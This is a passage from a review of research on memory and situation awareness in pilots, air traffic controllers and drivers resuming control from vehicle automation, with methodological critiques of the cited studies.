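All of this depends on a score calculated by subtracting a pilot's recall of impossible cockpits from their recall of real ones. The subtraction removes the advantage of a pilot who simply has an excellent memory and so remembers both kinds well. But it can also give the same score to pilots whose recall differs. A pilot who scores 0.80 on real cockpits and 0.52 on impossible ones gets 0.28, and so does one who scores 0.50 and 0.22.

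Subtracting one score from the other also combines their measurement errors. The published spreads imply that the instructors' scores on real and impossible cockpits correlated at about 0.8. With a correlation that high, subtraction removes most of the stable differences between people but leaves the errors in. Such noise usually hides relationships, so the fact that the measure predicted anything counts in its favor. Because of the noise, a weak correlation between the measure and capacity is only weak evidence that the two are separate.

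A more basic doubt is that pilots with high skill scores may have rebuilt the cockpit from one remembered phrase, using their knowledge of how instruments go together. Someone who recalls only "climbing turn to the left" can work out that the nose was up, that the wings tilted left, and that the climb and turn indicators pointed the matching way, and each correct direction earns marks. In an impossible cockpit the same reasoning gives wrong answers. Sohn and Doane think that pilots organise their memory by familiar scripts such as level flight, cruise climb or descent to land, which would produce both real recall and this kind of rebuilding. To separate the two, an experimenter would need possible cockpits in which one reading departs from the script.

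Sohn and Doane always showed the impossible cockpits last so that they would not change how pilots looked at the normal ones. Any tiredness or confusion with earlier cockpits would therefore have lowered only the scores for the impossible cockpits, raising every pilot's difference score. This effect is plausible, since Chase and Ericsson's runners made more errors as a session went on. It would distort the comparison between groups only if students and instructors tired differently.

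The snapshots were also static. In a real cockpit the needles move, and the pilot looks back and forth between them and can reread a value he has forgotten. He seldom needs to remember eight values through half a minute of distraction. If LT-WM skill is limited to the activity a person has practised, a test with still pictures may underestimate what experienced pilots can do.

The "experts" were a mixed group too. They averaged 907 flight hours with a standard deviation of 1,501, so a few instructors must have flown thousands of hours and most well below the average. Some instructors may have been closer in flight hours to the students than to their most experienced colleagues.

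### Two follow-up studies

Sohn and Doane's 2004 study, *Memory Processes of Flight Situation Awareness*, divided both capacity and LT-WM skill into spatial and verbal parts. Spatial capacity best predicted the situation awareness of novices. For experts, the best predictor was a spatial LT-WM score based on how attitude (pitch and bank together) and engine power combine. A pilot controls an aircraft by setting attitude and power, and speed, height and heading follow from them. An expert who has stored attitude and power can therefore infer much of the rest. This fits the idea that experts file a situation under a few cues, but it fits equally well the idea that they rebuild the situation from a schema.

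*New Measure of Complex Cognitive Abilities* (Doane, 2003) reports a further study with 52 US Navy student and instructor pilots. This time the capacity test resembled flying. Pilots judged whether the aircraft on an attitude indicator, the instrument with the artificial horizon, was pointing up or down, and had to remember which way the horizon tilted. Students and instructors again had the same capacity, instructors again had more LT-WM skill, and the two measures did not correlate. In the situation awareness test, pilots also had to choose the control movements that would bring the aircraft to its goal.

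Capacity predicted how often novices chose the wrong controls, and LT-WM skill predicted how well experts did on the situation awareness task. Because these are different outcomes, the results don't show that skill replaces capacity as the predictor of any one ability as pilots become experts. Doane had hoped to give the Navy tests for selecting recruits and to study the effects of stress, but she received funding for only one of the three years she had applied for.

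### Knowledge that does not make up for capacity

Skill did not make up for a small working memory capacity in a 2002 study outside aviation, in which David Hambrick and Randall Engle tested people's memory for a fictional radio broadcast of a baseball game. Hahn and Kellogg (2018) report in *Understanding How Working Memory Capacity and Domain-Specific Knowledge Influence Memory Performance* that people with more capacity remembered more of the game, and that this advantage was largest among those who already knew a lot about baseball.

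Hahn and Kellogg sort such findings into three patterns. They count Sohn and Doane's pilots as evidence for compensation.

| As knowledge grows, capacity matters | Name of the pattern | Where researchers have found it |
|---|---|---|
| less | compensation | pilots; geologists mapping bedrock |
| more | rich-get-richer | baseball on the radio; learners of Spanish recalling a text |
| just as much | independent influences | tracking baseball players or spaceships; poker; pianists playing at sight |

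Hahn and Kellogg's own experiment belongs in the bottom row. In it, 70 students watched video of half-innings from two World Series games and described each from memory. During one of the two descriptions, they also had to keep six-digit numbers in mind. Baseball knowledge and working-memory capacity both improved recall, and the benefit of each was about the same whatever the level of the other. The digits reduced recall as much among students who knew baseball well as among those who did not. That last result is compatible with LT-WM theory, because an expert must still hold the retrieval cues in attention while recalling, and the digits also take up attention.

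The theory also has a more general defence against the baseball studies. A knowledge test covers rules and terms, and a fan can know them all without ever having practised remembering an inning. LT-WM requires practice that makes demands on memory, which pilots and instructors get and fans mostly don't. This defence does not work for pianists. Researchers counted their hours of deliberate practice, and pianists with more working-memory capacity still played better at sight. *Limits on the Predictive Power of Domain-Specific Experience and Knowledge*, a review of such work, concludes that working-memory capacity predicts performance in complex tasks even among very experienced people.

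Chance can also produce such a mixture. Interactions are hard to detect in samples of 50 or 70 people, so some of the studies that found independent influences may have missed one. An interaction that barely reaches significance, as in the 2003 study, often fails to replicate. The safest reading is that skill and capacity both help. It is at best likely that skill replaces capacity in some tasks, and judging a cockpit may be one of them.

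### Professional pilots in a simulator

Having experienced pilots fly a whole route is a harder test than using still pictures. *Effects of working memory, attention, and expertise on pilots’ situation awareness* (Cak, Say and Mısırlısoy, 2020) measured the situation awareness of 36 professional pilots as they flew a difficult scenario in a full-flight simulator. The researchers sometimes froze the simulation to question the pilots, and at other times questioned them while they were flying, with the instruments still in front of them.

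The two sets of scores did not correlate. Working-memory capacity and expertise best predicted scores when the simulation was paused. Expertise also predicted scores in flight, as did two attentional abilities, inhibition (suppressing a habitual response) and dividing attention between tasks.

This agrees with the difference between recalling a situation and recognising it afresh. When experimenters freeze a simulator, they normally blank the displays, so the pilot must answer from memory and is limited by its capacity. A pilot questioned in flight can look at the displays, so his answers depend on attention and knowing where to look. The two methods of questioning seem to measure different things under the same name, so a finding about "situation awareness" depends on which method the researcher chose.

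Working-memory capacity still mattered among these professional pilots, which is awkward for LT-WM theory. They had flown 2,096 hours on average, more than twice as many as Sohn and Doane's instructors, according to *Effects of Working Memory, Attention, and Expertise on Pilots’ Situation Awareness*, Çak's (2011) doctoral thesis on the same experiment. However, the researchers did not measure LT-WM skill, so we don't know whether the pilots with most of it depended less on capacity. They measured expertise by hours in a full-flight simulator, 46.8 on average, which may partly reflect familiarity with simulators. Capacity and expertise explained 58% of the variance in answers given while the simulator was frozen, and inhibition, divided attention and expertise explained 52% in the other answers. With only 36 pilots, these percentages are probably somewhat inflated.

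Özcan, Çakır and Say (2013), in *Exploring the Effects of Working Memory Capacity, Attention, and Expertise*, found different results in a second group, simulator pilots whose cognitive abilities and level of expertise resembled those of the professionals. Their situation awareness was related to expertise and inhibition but not to working memory or divided attention. The researchers suspect that simulator pilots practise less systematically. If so, hours of practice are a poor guide to what a person has learned to store.

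### Experienced crews who forget a step

Besides losing track of the state of the aircraft, pilots can forget a routine step. In *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory* (2006), NASA researcher Key Dismukes looked at the 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 in which investigators named crew error as a cause. In five of them, the crew had unintentionally left out a normal step that they had carried out on thousands of earlier flights.

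In 1994 an airliner ran off the runway at New York's LaGuardia airport after its crew abandoned the take-off at high speed because their airspeed readings looked wrong. They had not switched on the heating that keeps ice off the speed sensors. In two other accidents, the crews had not set the flaps and slats, movable parts of the wing that provide extra lift for take-off. In another, the crew had not set the hydraulic pumps high enough to lower the landing gear. In the fifth, the crew had not armed the spoilers, wing panels that help an aircraft stop after landing. Dismukes stresses that many factors contributed to each accident.

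Prospective memory is remembering to do something later. A person forms an intention, does other things for a while, and then has to recall the intention unprompted. People who forget can usually say afterwards exactly what they had meant to do, so the intention was still in long-term memory but they didn't retrieve it at the right moment. Dismukes and his colleagues also sampled a fifth of the incident reports that airline crews sent to a US safety database in one year. Of the 75 reports in which they could clearly identify a memory failure, 74 involved forgotten intentions and one involved forgotten content. The true imbalance may be smaller, because pilots tend to notice a missed step but may never find out that they misremembered a number.

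Missing cues can explain these lapses, as LT-WM theory would predict. At many airlines, for example, crews normally set the flaps right after the checklist that follows engine start, so finishing the checklist reminds them. If there is slush on the taxiway, they have to wait until after taxiing so that it doesn't spray onto the flaps and freeze. By then the checklist is long finished, and nothing around them reminds them to set the flaps. A fixed order helps pilots, as it helped Edwards and Gronlund's students, but not when a step has to move.

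Habit can also lead pilots to take the wrong action. A crew that has always turned to a heading of 300 degrees after leaving a certain airport may still level the wings at 300 on the one occasion it is told to turn to 330. Crews must sometimes remember to do things that come up only once. A controller may ask a crew at 15,000 feet to report passing 10,000, and the crew may have to remember this for five minutes while their work keeps them from looking at the altimeter. Watching for rare events is difficult for a similar reason. Pilots who seldom met conflicting traffic scanned the whole sky less and less often.

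Interruptions are most common at the gate, where flight attendants, mechanics and gate agents interrupt a long series of preparations. Afterwards, pilots often go on to the next task and never return to the one they left. In an experiment by Rahul Dodhia and Dismukes, people answered blocks of exam questions, and occasionally a different block suddenly replaced the one they were working on. They knew they should then press a key to return to the unfinished block, but they got no prompt when it was time.

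| What the experimenters changed | Share of interrupted blocks resumed |
|---|---|
| nothing | 48% |
| a four-second reminder to return, shown as the interruption began | 65% |
| a blank screen for four seconds as the interruption began | 65% |
| a message at the end saying that the interruption was over | 90% |
| 8 to 12 seconds with a countdown before the next block | 88% |

The blank screen worked as well as the written reminder, so people seem to have needed a moment at the start of the interruption to register that they were leaving something unfinished. Help at the end did more, which suggests that most of those who forgot still had the intention but nothing prompted them to think of it. The participants were doing an unfamiliar exercise, so the percentages don't measure how often airline crews forget. But in one respect remembering is harder in the cockpit, because no message appears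 when a mechanic has finished talking. The pilots turn back to a panel full of cues for jobs still to be done, and often nothing on it shows that they left one halfway.

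## Air traffic controllers and a scene that keeps changing

In the interruption experiments described so far, the chess positions, the texts and the tank game were the same after the break as before it, so an accurate memory of them was still correct. But an airliner flying at 450 knots covers 7.5 nautical miles in a minute, and meanwhile others climb, turn or leave, so a controller who remembers exactly where the aircraft were two minutes ago is wrong about where nearly all of them are now.

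An en route controller keeps aircraft a safe distance apart in a sector, a block of airspace that they cross between airports. Each aircraft on the radar display has a data tag, a small label with details such as its call sign, altitude and speed. The controller also notes each aircraft's progress and instructions on its own flight strip. Stein and Garland (1993) write in *Air Traffic Controller Working Memory*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that controllers retain flight information mainly for three to five minutes of immediate use and then discard it. Controllers therefore have to replace information in memory as well as keep it.

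### Finding the latest value

Suppose a controller clears a flight to climb to 24,000 feet, then to 28,000 and then to 31,000. All three numbers are now linked to the same cue, the flight's altitude, but only the last is useful. According to Hambrick's summary, Ericsson and Kintsch propose that the controller relies on recency, as users of an imagined abacus do. When he thinks of the flight's altitude, he retrieves the number he stored last, without having to erase the others. Links based on meaning help when he needs the information for longer. For example, if a restaurant guest changes his mind, a waiter can link the new dish to the rest of the order.

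Old values can still interfere with new ones. When the runners recalled digits, they sometimes gave a group from the previous row. Long breaks probably make this worse. One minute after the last instruction, the 31,000 is one minute old and the 28,000 perhaps three. After a ten-minute break they are 11 and 13 minutes old, so they are harder to tell apart by age. Delaney expects working-memory capacity to matter most for experts when interruptions are extremely long or there is much similar material, because people with more capacity are better at narrowing down a search in memory.

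Recency has another limit that no memory skill can remove. It leads a person to the latest value they stored, which is current only if it hasn't changed since. A controller who was away when a colleague cleared the flight from 31,000 to 35,000 feet will quickly and confidently remember 31,000.

A controller can avoid some of this updating by storing something that stays true for longer. An aircraft's position is out of date within seconds, but "climbing to 31,000 feet on the way to Memphis" remains true until someone changes the instruction, and the controller can work out the rough position from it. Some controllers seem to remember traffic this way. In *A Naturalistic Study of Long-term Working Memory Capacity* (Jaworski, 2013), one controller said in an interview that he imagined himself in the pilot's seat when he gave a clearance: "As I am reading it, I am flying it."

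### Three controllers and a blank map

The participants in Jaworski's master's thesis were three retired controllers with 23 to 34 years of experience who now taught air traffic control at a university. Each worked four simulated scenarios of 28 minutes, two with a radar display and two without. In the scenarios without radar, he followed the flights by radio after 12 minutes of planning with the flight strips. Twice during each scenario, at times the controller could not predict, and again at the end, an assistant switched off the display and put a blank map of the sector in front of him. He then had up to four minutes to say everything he remembered about the traffic, in any order.

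| Average per pause | Controller 1 | Controller 2 | Controller 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar: aircraft recalled / present | 7.3 / 8.7 | 6.5 / 7.2 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| No radar: aircraft recalled / present | 5.3 / 7.5 | 4.5 / 6.5 | 3.5 / 5.8 |
| Radar: altitude given, share of recalled aircraft | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| No radar: altitude given | 88% | 74% | 95% |
| Radar: instruction given | 59% | 48% | 58% |
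| No radar: instruction given | 78% | 52% | 100% |

Triplett, Jaworski and Neville (2014), in *An Examination of Long-Term Working Memory Capacity*, reported an average capacity of five to eight aircraft with radar and three to six without, with two or three details for most of them. These numbers are not a clean measure of capacity, because the controllers could not recall more aircraft than were there, and in three of the 18 radar pauses they recalled every one. The scenarios without radar also had fewer aircraft. Adding up the thesis's counts for all three controllers, they recalled 82% of the aircraft with radar and 67% without, so the radar advantage in this sample is real but smaller than the raw numbers suggest.

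The controllers always recalled the traffic one aircraft at a time, usually giving its position first and then its call sign. Controllers with radar tended to give its altitude or speed next, while those without radar tended to give the instruction they had issued to it. Triplett and colleagues suggest that controllers store information about aircraft in frames with slots for particular kinds of data, an idea from Gary Klein's theory of how people make sense of a situation. Jaworski describes a frame for each aircraft, with slots for position, call sign, tag data and instruction, and a larger frame for the airspace that holds them all. These frames work much like the templates that Gobet and Simon proposed for chess. Jaworski also thinks that each detail served as a cue for the next, as in LT-WM theory, but he concedes that his only evidence is the consistent order of recall and the controllers'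 pauses and body language.

The test may have produced some of that order, since a controller given a blank map will naturally start by pointing to a place on it. Jaworski also noticed that the controllers often began with the aircraft they had spoken to last, which would fit a memory organised by recency. He had no transcripts of the radio traffic, so he could not check this, or whether the controllers had given the instructions they recalled. The thesis therefore cannot show how often a controller reported an altitude or instruction that had since changed, which would be the most useful thing to know about memory for a live scene.

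Triplett and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out that the controllers used working memory alone. The controllers began to speak as soon as the display went dark, so no other task had displaced the traffic from working memory. Seven separate aircraft would exceed the usual estimate of working memory's capacity, three to five chunks, but a controller may hold two aircraft on crossing routes as one chunk. Having the controllers first count backwards for half a minute, as Sohn and Doane had their pilots do, would have helped to show whether they also used long-term working memory.

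Results from three experts can show a pattern worth testing, but not that it comes from expertise, because nobody knows what beginners would have recalled in the same scenarios. Jaworski planned to repeat the study with student controllers. He did not include meaningless traffic, the equivalent of the meaningless positions that in chess separate knowledge of the game from a good memory. The three men had worked and taught under the same system, so their agreement may be partly due to shared training. They had been retired for 18 years on average, so their scores may be lower than those of working controllers.

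Gronlund, Ohrt and colleagues (1998), in *Role of Memory in Air Traffic Control*, tested how well instructors at the FAA's academy remembered the altitude, speed and radar position of the aircraft in their sector. The instructors' memory for an aircraft's altitude and speed depended on how important the aircraft was, but not on how often they had dealt with it. Neither factor affected their memory for its position. The researchers hypothesize that controllers use position to decide which aircraft could come into conflict. This would explain why position came first in Jaworski's study, and it fits the view that people store what means something to them, whether or not they have repeated it.

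### What controllers leave to the strips

Jaworski's controllers never recalled an aircraft's type or destination. They gave nearly every call sign, but they read these from the flight strips, which were still in view. One explained that he didn't try to remember call signs because they were on the strip and the radar display. So the three men mostly remembered information that changes, such as position and altitude, and relied on the strips for fixed details.

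Controllers have to think about altitudes and directions constantly to keep aircraft apart, and they store them in memory as they do so. They need a call sign only when they speak to the pilot, and they can find it at a glance. They therefore remember values that change, even though a display is most useful for such values.

Jaworski concludes that data tags might need to show only position, call sign, altitude and speed, on the grounds that controllers recalled these. But his own findings weaken this argument, because controllers hardly ever mentioned speed and did not remember call signs. People may fail to recall information because they don't need it or because they rely on seeing it on the display, and removing it would hurt them only in the second case.

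Strips also help with updating. In an example from Stein and Garland, a controller sees that two flights may come into conflict and puts their strips side by side as a reminder. He tells one of them to climb, crosses out 300 on its strip and writes 320 beside it, for 32,000 feet. Because the old value is crossed out, he doesn't have to remember which of the two is more recent. The position of the strips also records that he was worried about these two flights, which no radar display would show.

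### A phone call in the middle of an approach

Controlled experiments on interrupted controllers are few, and the clearest one used beginners. In *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 44 new graduates in air traffic management guide five simulated aircraft to a landing. As the third aircraft began its final approach, half of them had to answer the telephone and pass on a message, which took about 15 seconds. Everyone then rated their own situation awareness, and the interrupted group averaged 73.2 points, compared with 86.4 for the other group.

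The score adds the graduates' ratings of how well they understood the situation and how much attention they had to spare, then subtracts their rating of how much attention the task demanded. It does not measure what they knew about the traffic. An interrupted person could have understood everything and still scored 13 points lower for finding the task more demanding. The researchers did not report errors or the time people took to get back to work. They also describe the control group unclearly, saying that these graduates worked without a break but also that they answered a telephone while completing the task.

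A second experiment with 80 graduates varied whether the main task and the interruption used sight or hearing. Interruptions did more harm when both used the same sense, and visual interruptions did more harm than spoken ones. This suggests that looking away from the screen does harm apart from any loss of memory. Neither experiment included experienced controllers, so neither tested whether LT-WM protects people who have it.

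Zhou and colleagues also point out that a controller who returns from an interruption should not simply continue where he stopped, because the most urgent conflict may have changed. A quick return to the interrupted task can therefore be a mistake in a live scene, so resumption lag alone is a poor measure of recovery.

### Taking over a colleague's sector

When one controller relieves another, the incoming controller knows the job and the sector but did not see how the current traffic developed. Handovers therefore resemble an experiment on whether people need a stored memory of a situation to recover it, although nobody designed them as one. The outgoing controller gives a spoken briefing from a checklist, and the FAA records it.

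In *En Route Operational Errors*, Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough (2008) studied 1,965 cases from 2001 to 2004 in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow because of something a controller did or failed to do. They wanted to know why so many of these errors happen soon after a handover. In an earlier analysis they cite, 15 to 18% of all errors occurred in each of the first three ten-minute periods after a controller took over, and their own data look similar.

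These shares don't prove that the first minutes are riskier than later ones, because only turns at a position that last longer than 50 minutes reach the sixth ten-minute period. If half of all controllers were relieved within 50 minutes, the sixth period would have half as many errors as the first even if the risk never changed. To calculate the risk per minute, the researchers would have needed to know how many controllers were working at each stage, and they didn't have those figures.

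Investigators had blamed the briefing for 455 of the errors, and 21% of these happened in the first ten minutes. They recorded what was wrong with the briefing in only 37 cases, of which just over half happened in the first ten minutes and about a fifth in the next ten. That drop is too steep to be explained by controllers leaving, unless a great many leave after ten minutes. It may be partly because investigators had more reason to look closely at a briefing when the error followed soon after it.

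In the first ten minutes, investigators noted nine times that the new controller had not used information from the briefing, and five times that the briefing was incomplete. In the next ten minutes, the counts were two and four. The numbers are small, but they show that a controller can hear a fact and still not use it when he needs it. Under LT-WM theory, he may not have linked the fact to the aircraft it concerned, so seeing that aircraft did not remind him of it. He may also have remembered the fact and misjudged its importance, and the records don't show which happened.

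Bailey and colleagues describe an idealised model, developed for the European agency Eurocontrol, of how a controller should take over.

1. He recalls what the sector normally looks like and reads the latest notices about it.
2. He scans the radar display and the strips and watches his colleague work.
3. During the briefing, he works out his colleague's plan for the traffic.
4. He projects that plan forward and looks for conflicts that the briefing left out.
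5. He adopts the plan or changes it, and takes over.

The model includes a shortcut in which the incoming controller skips his colleague's plan and relies on past experience of the sector. He then recognises the type of traffic situation but does not know the details of this one, such as that his colleague meant to turn a certain aircraft within the next ten minutes. The display may not show this intention, and the two controllers may have little time to notice what he missed, because the outgoing controller usually watches for less than 30 seconds after the handover.

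To estimate whether newcomers were mentally ready, the researchers counted errors in which investigators had found that the controller failed to detect, understand or project what was on the radar display. These are Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Such failures appeared in 70% of the errors blamed on briefings. The published totals imply the same share for the other errors, so poor awareness of the display does not distinguish bad handovers.

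### Coming back to a working screen

A controller returning from a break doesn't have to recall the altitudes he saw earlier, and he is better off not trying, because the radar display shows the current ones. How fast he recovers his grasp of the situation should then depend mainly on how quickly he can find the aircraft that matter, using schemas and practised scanning. An equally skilled colleague could do much the same.

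The FAA's list of topics for the briefing indicates what a controller still has to remember, such as aircraft cleared for takeoff but not yet in the air, agreements with neighbouring controllers, and pilots waiting for an answer. These are easy to miss on a radar display or do not appear there at all. They also change less often than aircraft positions do, so a memory of them is more likely to still be correct after a few minutes.

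A running display shows the present state but not what has changed. An aircraft that turned while the controller was away looks like one that was always on that course. He can notice the turn only if he remembers the old course and compares it with the new one, so an outdated memory is useful for detecting changes.

Designers can build aids that do some of that comparison. The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* describes an experiment in which people commanded a simulated team that flew drones on an urgent mission. Those who had an aid recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately. The aid may have helped the commanders remember what they already knew, or it may have given them the information they needed. To find out which, an experimenter would have to give the same aid to someone who had never seen the mission before.

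## Drivers who take back control from automation

Drivers of automated cars often have no memory of the situation to draw on when they take back control, whereas an air traffic controller returning from a break still remembers which flights he cleared and what he meant to do with them. A conditionally automated car (level 3 on the industry's scale) does all the driving on certain roads, and the driver may read or watch a film. When the car encounters something it cannot handle, it alerts the driver, who has a few seconds to resume control.

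Baumann, Rösler and Krems (2007), in *Situation Awareness and Secondary Task Performance While Driving*, write that drivers use attention and working memory to construct, maintain and update a mental representation of the traffic. A driver who reads while the car drives itself does none of this. In six minutes at 110 km/h he travels 11 kilometres, and by then most of the cars he last noticed have gone. He may still know which motorway he is on and where he wants to leave it, but he has stored nothing about the cars now around him, so he has little to recall. If experienced drivers still do better than beginners, they must be either recognising the scene afresh through schemas or simply handling the car better.

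Drivers react quickly to an alert. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers taking over from automation. It defines takeover time as the time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. In one analysis it cites, of 520 cases from the literature, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, and the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. But a driver can brake before knowing what is behind the car. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a harder task during the automated drive made the takeover worse without delaying the return of drivers' hands to the wheel.

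### Hazards that have not appeared yet

Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016) make a similar objection in *Are experienced drivers quicker to regain full situation awareness*. They argue that reaction times and steady steering matter for safety but do not fully capture what a driver understands. They prefer to count the latent hazards that drivers anticipate, a measure from an earlier experiment.

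A latent hazard is a spot where danger could appear but has not, such as a van parked just before a pedestrian crossing. A driver who checks whether someone is about to step out from behind the van has anticipated the hazard. Latent hazards are a good test of schemas because nobody is in view yet, so the driver must rely on what he knows about vans and crossings.

In the earlier experiment, *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, people in a driving simulator either drove the whole way or had to take back control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. Those who took back control needed at least eight seconds to do as well as those who had driven throughout. The drivers were aged 18 to 22 and had little experience.

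Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016), in *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers*, then tested middle-aged drivers with the same intervals and comparison with manual driving. The middle-aged drivers anticipated more hazards overall than the younger ones, and they reached the level of manual driving sooner. The second finding matters more here because experienced drivers also anticipate more hazards when they drive the whole way themselves, so a higher score after an alert is weak evidence about takeovers in particular.

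The younger drivers in this comparison appear to come from the earlier experiment, so the two groups may have differed in more than driving experience. Age and experience are also correlated in such samples. The schema account predicts this result, but the result does not show that schemas produced it.

The manual drivers in these experiments were probably ahead because they were already scanning the road, while the others had to stop what they were doing and start. Although the manual drivers had watched the road all along, they would have had no memory of a parked van that came into view only a few seconds before the car reached it. If so, the eight seconds are mostly the time it takes to resume scanning the road as a driver does.

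The content of the alert also matters. *Effective cues for accelerating young drivers' time to transfer control* (2017) cites research in which a specific warning such as "crosswalk ahead" gave drivers better situation awareness than a general "take over control". The specific warning names the kind of situation, so drivers can use what they already know about it, including where to look for pedestrians.

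### Rebuilding a traffic scene

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured how a driver's picture of the traffic builds up over the first 20 seconds of viewing. Hazard tests don't measure this, because they show only whether a driver looks in the right place. The study showed 34 people 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars on it, seen from the driver's seat of a car doing about 100 km/h, with a rear-view mirror and two wing mirrors. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and then went black. The participants then placed the cars on an overhead map of the road and marked each as slower than their own car, faster, or equally fast.

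| What participants had to reproduce | When longer clips stopped helping reliably |
|---|---|
| the lane each car was in | after 3 seconds |
| the number of cars | after 7 seconds |
| how far away the cars were | after 12 seconds |
| whether each car was slower or faster | still improving at 20 seconds |

Some scenes were harder than others, so the researchers also compared two groups who watched clips of the same scene that ended at the same moment but differed in length. The group that saw the longer clip made smaller distance errors in 20 of the 24 scenes and smaller speed errors in 23.

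Eye tracking suggests why people grasp speed last. For the first few seconds, participants looked about equally at the road ahead and the mirrors, then more at the road and less often at the mirrors. Lu and colleagues think that people first find out where the cars are and only then follow individual ones. People can't see relative speed at a glance, because they have to work it out from changes in position. The other cars in the clips differed in speed from the participant's own by at most 2.5 metres per second, and some by only 1.25. At the smaller difference, the distance between the two cars changes by 25 metres in 20 seconds but by less than four metres in three seconds, which is hard to notice when the other car is 60 metres away.

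On a real motorway, drivers expect the overtaking lane to be faster and can assume so before checking. Lu and colleagues kept their scenes symmetrical by letting cars overtake on either side, so participants could not infer a car's speed from its lane. In this respect the clips resembled the random chess positions, and drivers may need less than 20 seconds to grasp real traffic. In other respects the task was easier than a takeover, because participants had not been reading, knew what the questions would be, and saw no car brake or change lanes. The 20 seconds are therefore only a rough guide to what a driver on the road would need.

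The test also requires participants to remember the scene for a few seconds, because it is gone when they begin to place the cars. Lu and colleagues note that people may forget some positions while they are busy with others. The researchers excluded two participants who had used their hands and fingers to keep track.

The participants were 20 to 31 years old and had held a licence for five years on average. Even in this young group, those who drove more often made smaller errors in distance and speed (correlations of about 0.4 and 0.35), but having held a licence for longer did not help. Participants who felt they had had enough time did no better than the rest.

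Other studies suggest that understanding takes longer than reacting. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites two in which drivers reacted best with six or seven seconds' warning, and another in which their situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds. According to Liang and colleagues, experimenters commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds' warning, and at least one study found that the drivers' situation awareness was still low at that point.

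Liang and colleagues found that giving drivers more warning improves takeovers up to a point and then makes them worse, because a driver who sees no reason for the alert may take it for a false alarm.

### How much experience helps in an emergency

Schnebelen and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, experienced drivers consistently took over better than novices, but not faster. One would expect this if schemas help drivers understand the scene, while getting hands and feet back to the controls is close to a reflex. But better steering would produce the same pattern, even if experienced drivers understood the scene no better than novices.

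In their own experiment, 113 drivers aged 20 to 60 faced a single emergency. The simulated car followed another at 110 km/h in the right-hand lane while the driver read a text for about six minutes. Two seconds after the text stopped, an alert sounded as the car ahead moved left, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds away. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and the first entered the driver's blind spot three seconds after the alert. The driver had five seconds from the end of the text to notice this car, and after that could only remember that it was there.

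Fifty drivers hit something, mostly that first fast car. Of the 63 who did not, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and let both cars pass, and 22 merged between them. Right after the drive, the researchers asked everyone to mark the other vehicles on a map and give their relative speeds. Drivers who avoided a collision did slightly better, though crashing may itself have affected what the others remembered.

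The researchers had 15 measurements of each driver, including age, driving experience and laboratory test results, and searched for the combination that best predicted who would avoid a collision. The best one used five measurements and classified 71% of the drivers correctly. Guessing "no collision" for everybody would have been right for 56%.

Spatial working memory, measured as the longest sequence of squares lighting up on a grid that a person could repeat, was the strongest predictor of avoiding a collision. A score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of avoiding one by about 1.57, and driving one standard deviation more kilometres per year multiplied them by 1.25. From the overall success rate of 56%, these increases correspond to roughly 66% and 61%. The best combination of predictors included neither age nor years since getting a licence, which agrees with Lu and colleagues'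 finding that frequent driving matters more than a long-held licence.

The evidence for mileage is weak, however. Mileage alone did not distinguish the drivers who crashed from those who did not. The researchers chose their combination from 32,767 candidates, so many that some would fit well by luck. The chosen combination never did as well on shuffled data, but they did not repeat the whole search on shuffled data, which would have been a harder test. The study also included no novices, as every driver had held a licence for at least two years and drove regularly.

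Sohn and Doane found some evidence that skill can make up for a small working-memory capacity in pilots. Among these drivers, however, capacity predicted success better than experience did. This is consistent with LT-WM theory, because the drivers had not been following the traffic and had only seconds to take it in. They had to keep in mind what they noticed in the mirror while they looked elsewhere, and Schnebelen and colleagues describe them as assessing the scene "almost from scratch".

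Unexpectedly, drivers who were better at ignoring distractions and at stopping a response they had begun were more likely to crash. The researchers suspect that these drivers ignored the road more completely while reading and were slower to return their attention to it. In Cak and colleagues' study, pilots who were better at suppressing a habitual response also had better situation awareness, but the pilots were already busy flying.

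Some studies find no effect of experience. In *Exploring Transitional Automation with New and Old Drivers* (2016), new drivers, other adults and seniors resumed control in a simulator, and the researchers found no significant differences in how they drove afterwards. This does not refute Wright and colleagues, who counted the hazards drivers anticipated, because a driver can keep to his lane without thinking about the van at the crossing. But it suggests that experience may not affect every measure. Findings on age are also mixed. Liang and colleagues cite one study in which older drivers took longer to resume control and another in which they did not.

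Fatigue is another possible explanation when experienced drivers do better. The University Record's *Research looks at younger drivers and autonomous vehicles* describes a University of Michigan study in which novice young drivers tired earlier than middle-aged ones during long automated drives, and tired drivers often failed to prevent a collision. Middle-aged drivers might therefore take over better just because they are more awake. Comparing the groups after both short and long automated drives could test this.

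### Operators who were never in the car

Remote operators assist or drive a vehicle from a distance, using its cameras. An operator who connects to a car stopped at an unexpected road closure knows even less about its situation than a driver who has been reading, because the driver at least knows where he was going and felt the car brake.

None of these experiments tested remote operators, but Lu and colleagues' participants were in a similar position. They sat at a monitor that showed only part of the surroundings, felt no motion, got no information about the other cars from sound, and saw a new scene each time. If their results carry over, a remote operator who joins a moving car would know the lanes and the number of cars within several seconds but would remain unsure about speeds for 20 seconds or more. Video delay could make this worse. If the car has stopped, she has more time, but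 she would still have to judge the speed of approaching traffic before moving off. A replay of the last 20 seconds before the car stopped would probably help, because it shows motion, which a single look at the scene does not.

### Giving some drivers an earlier look

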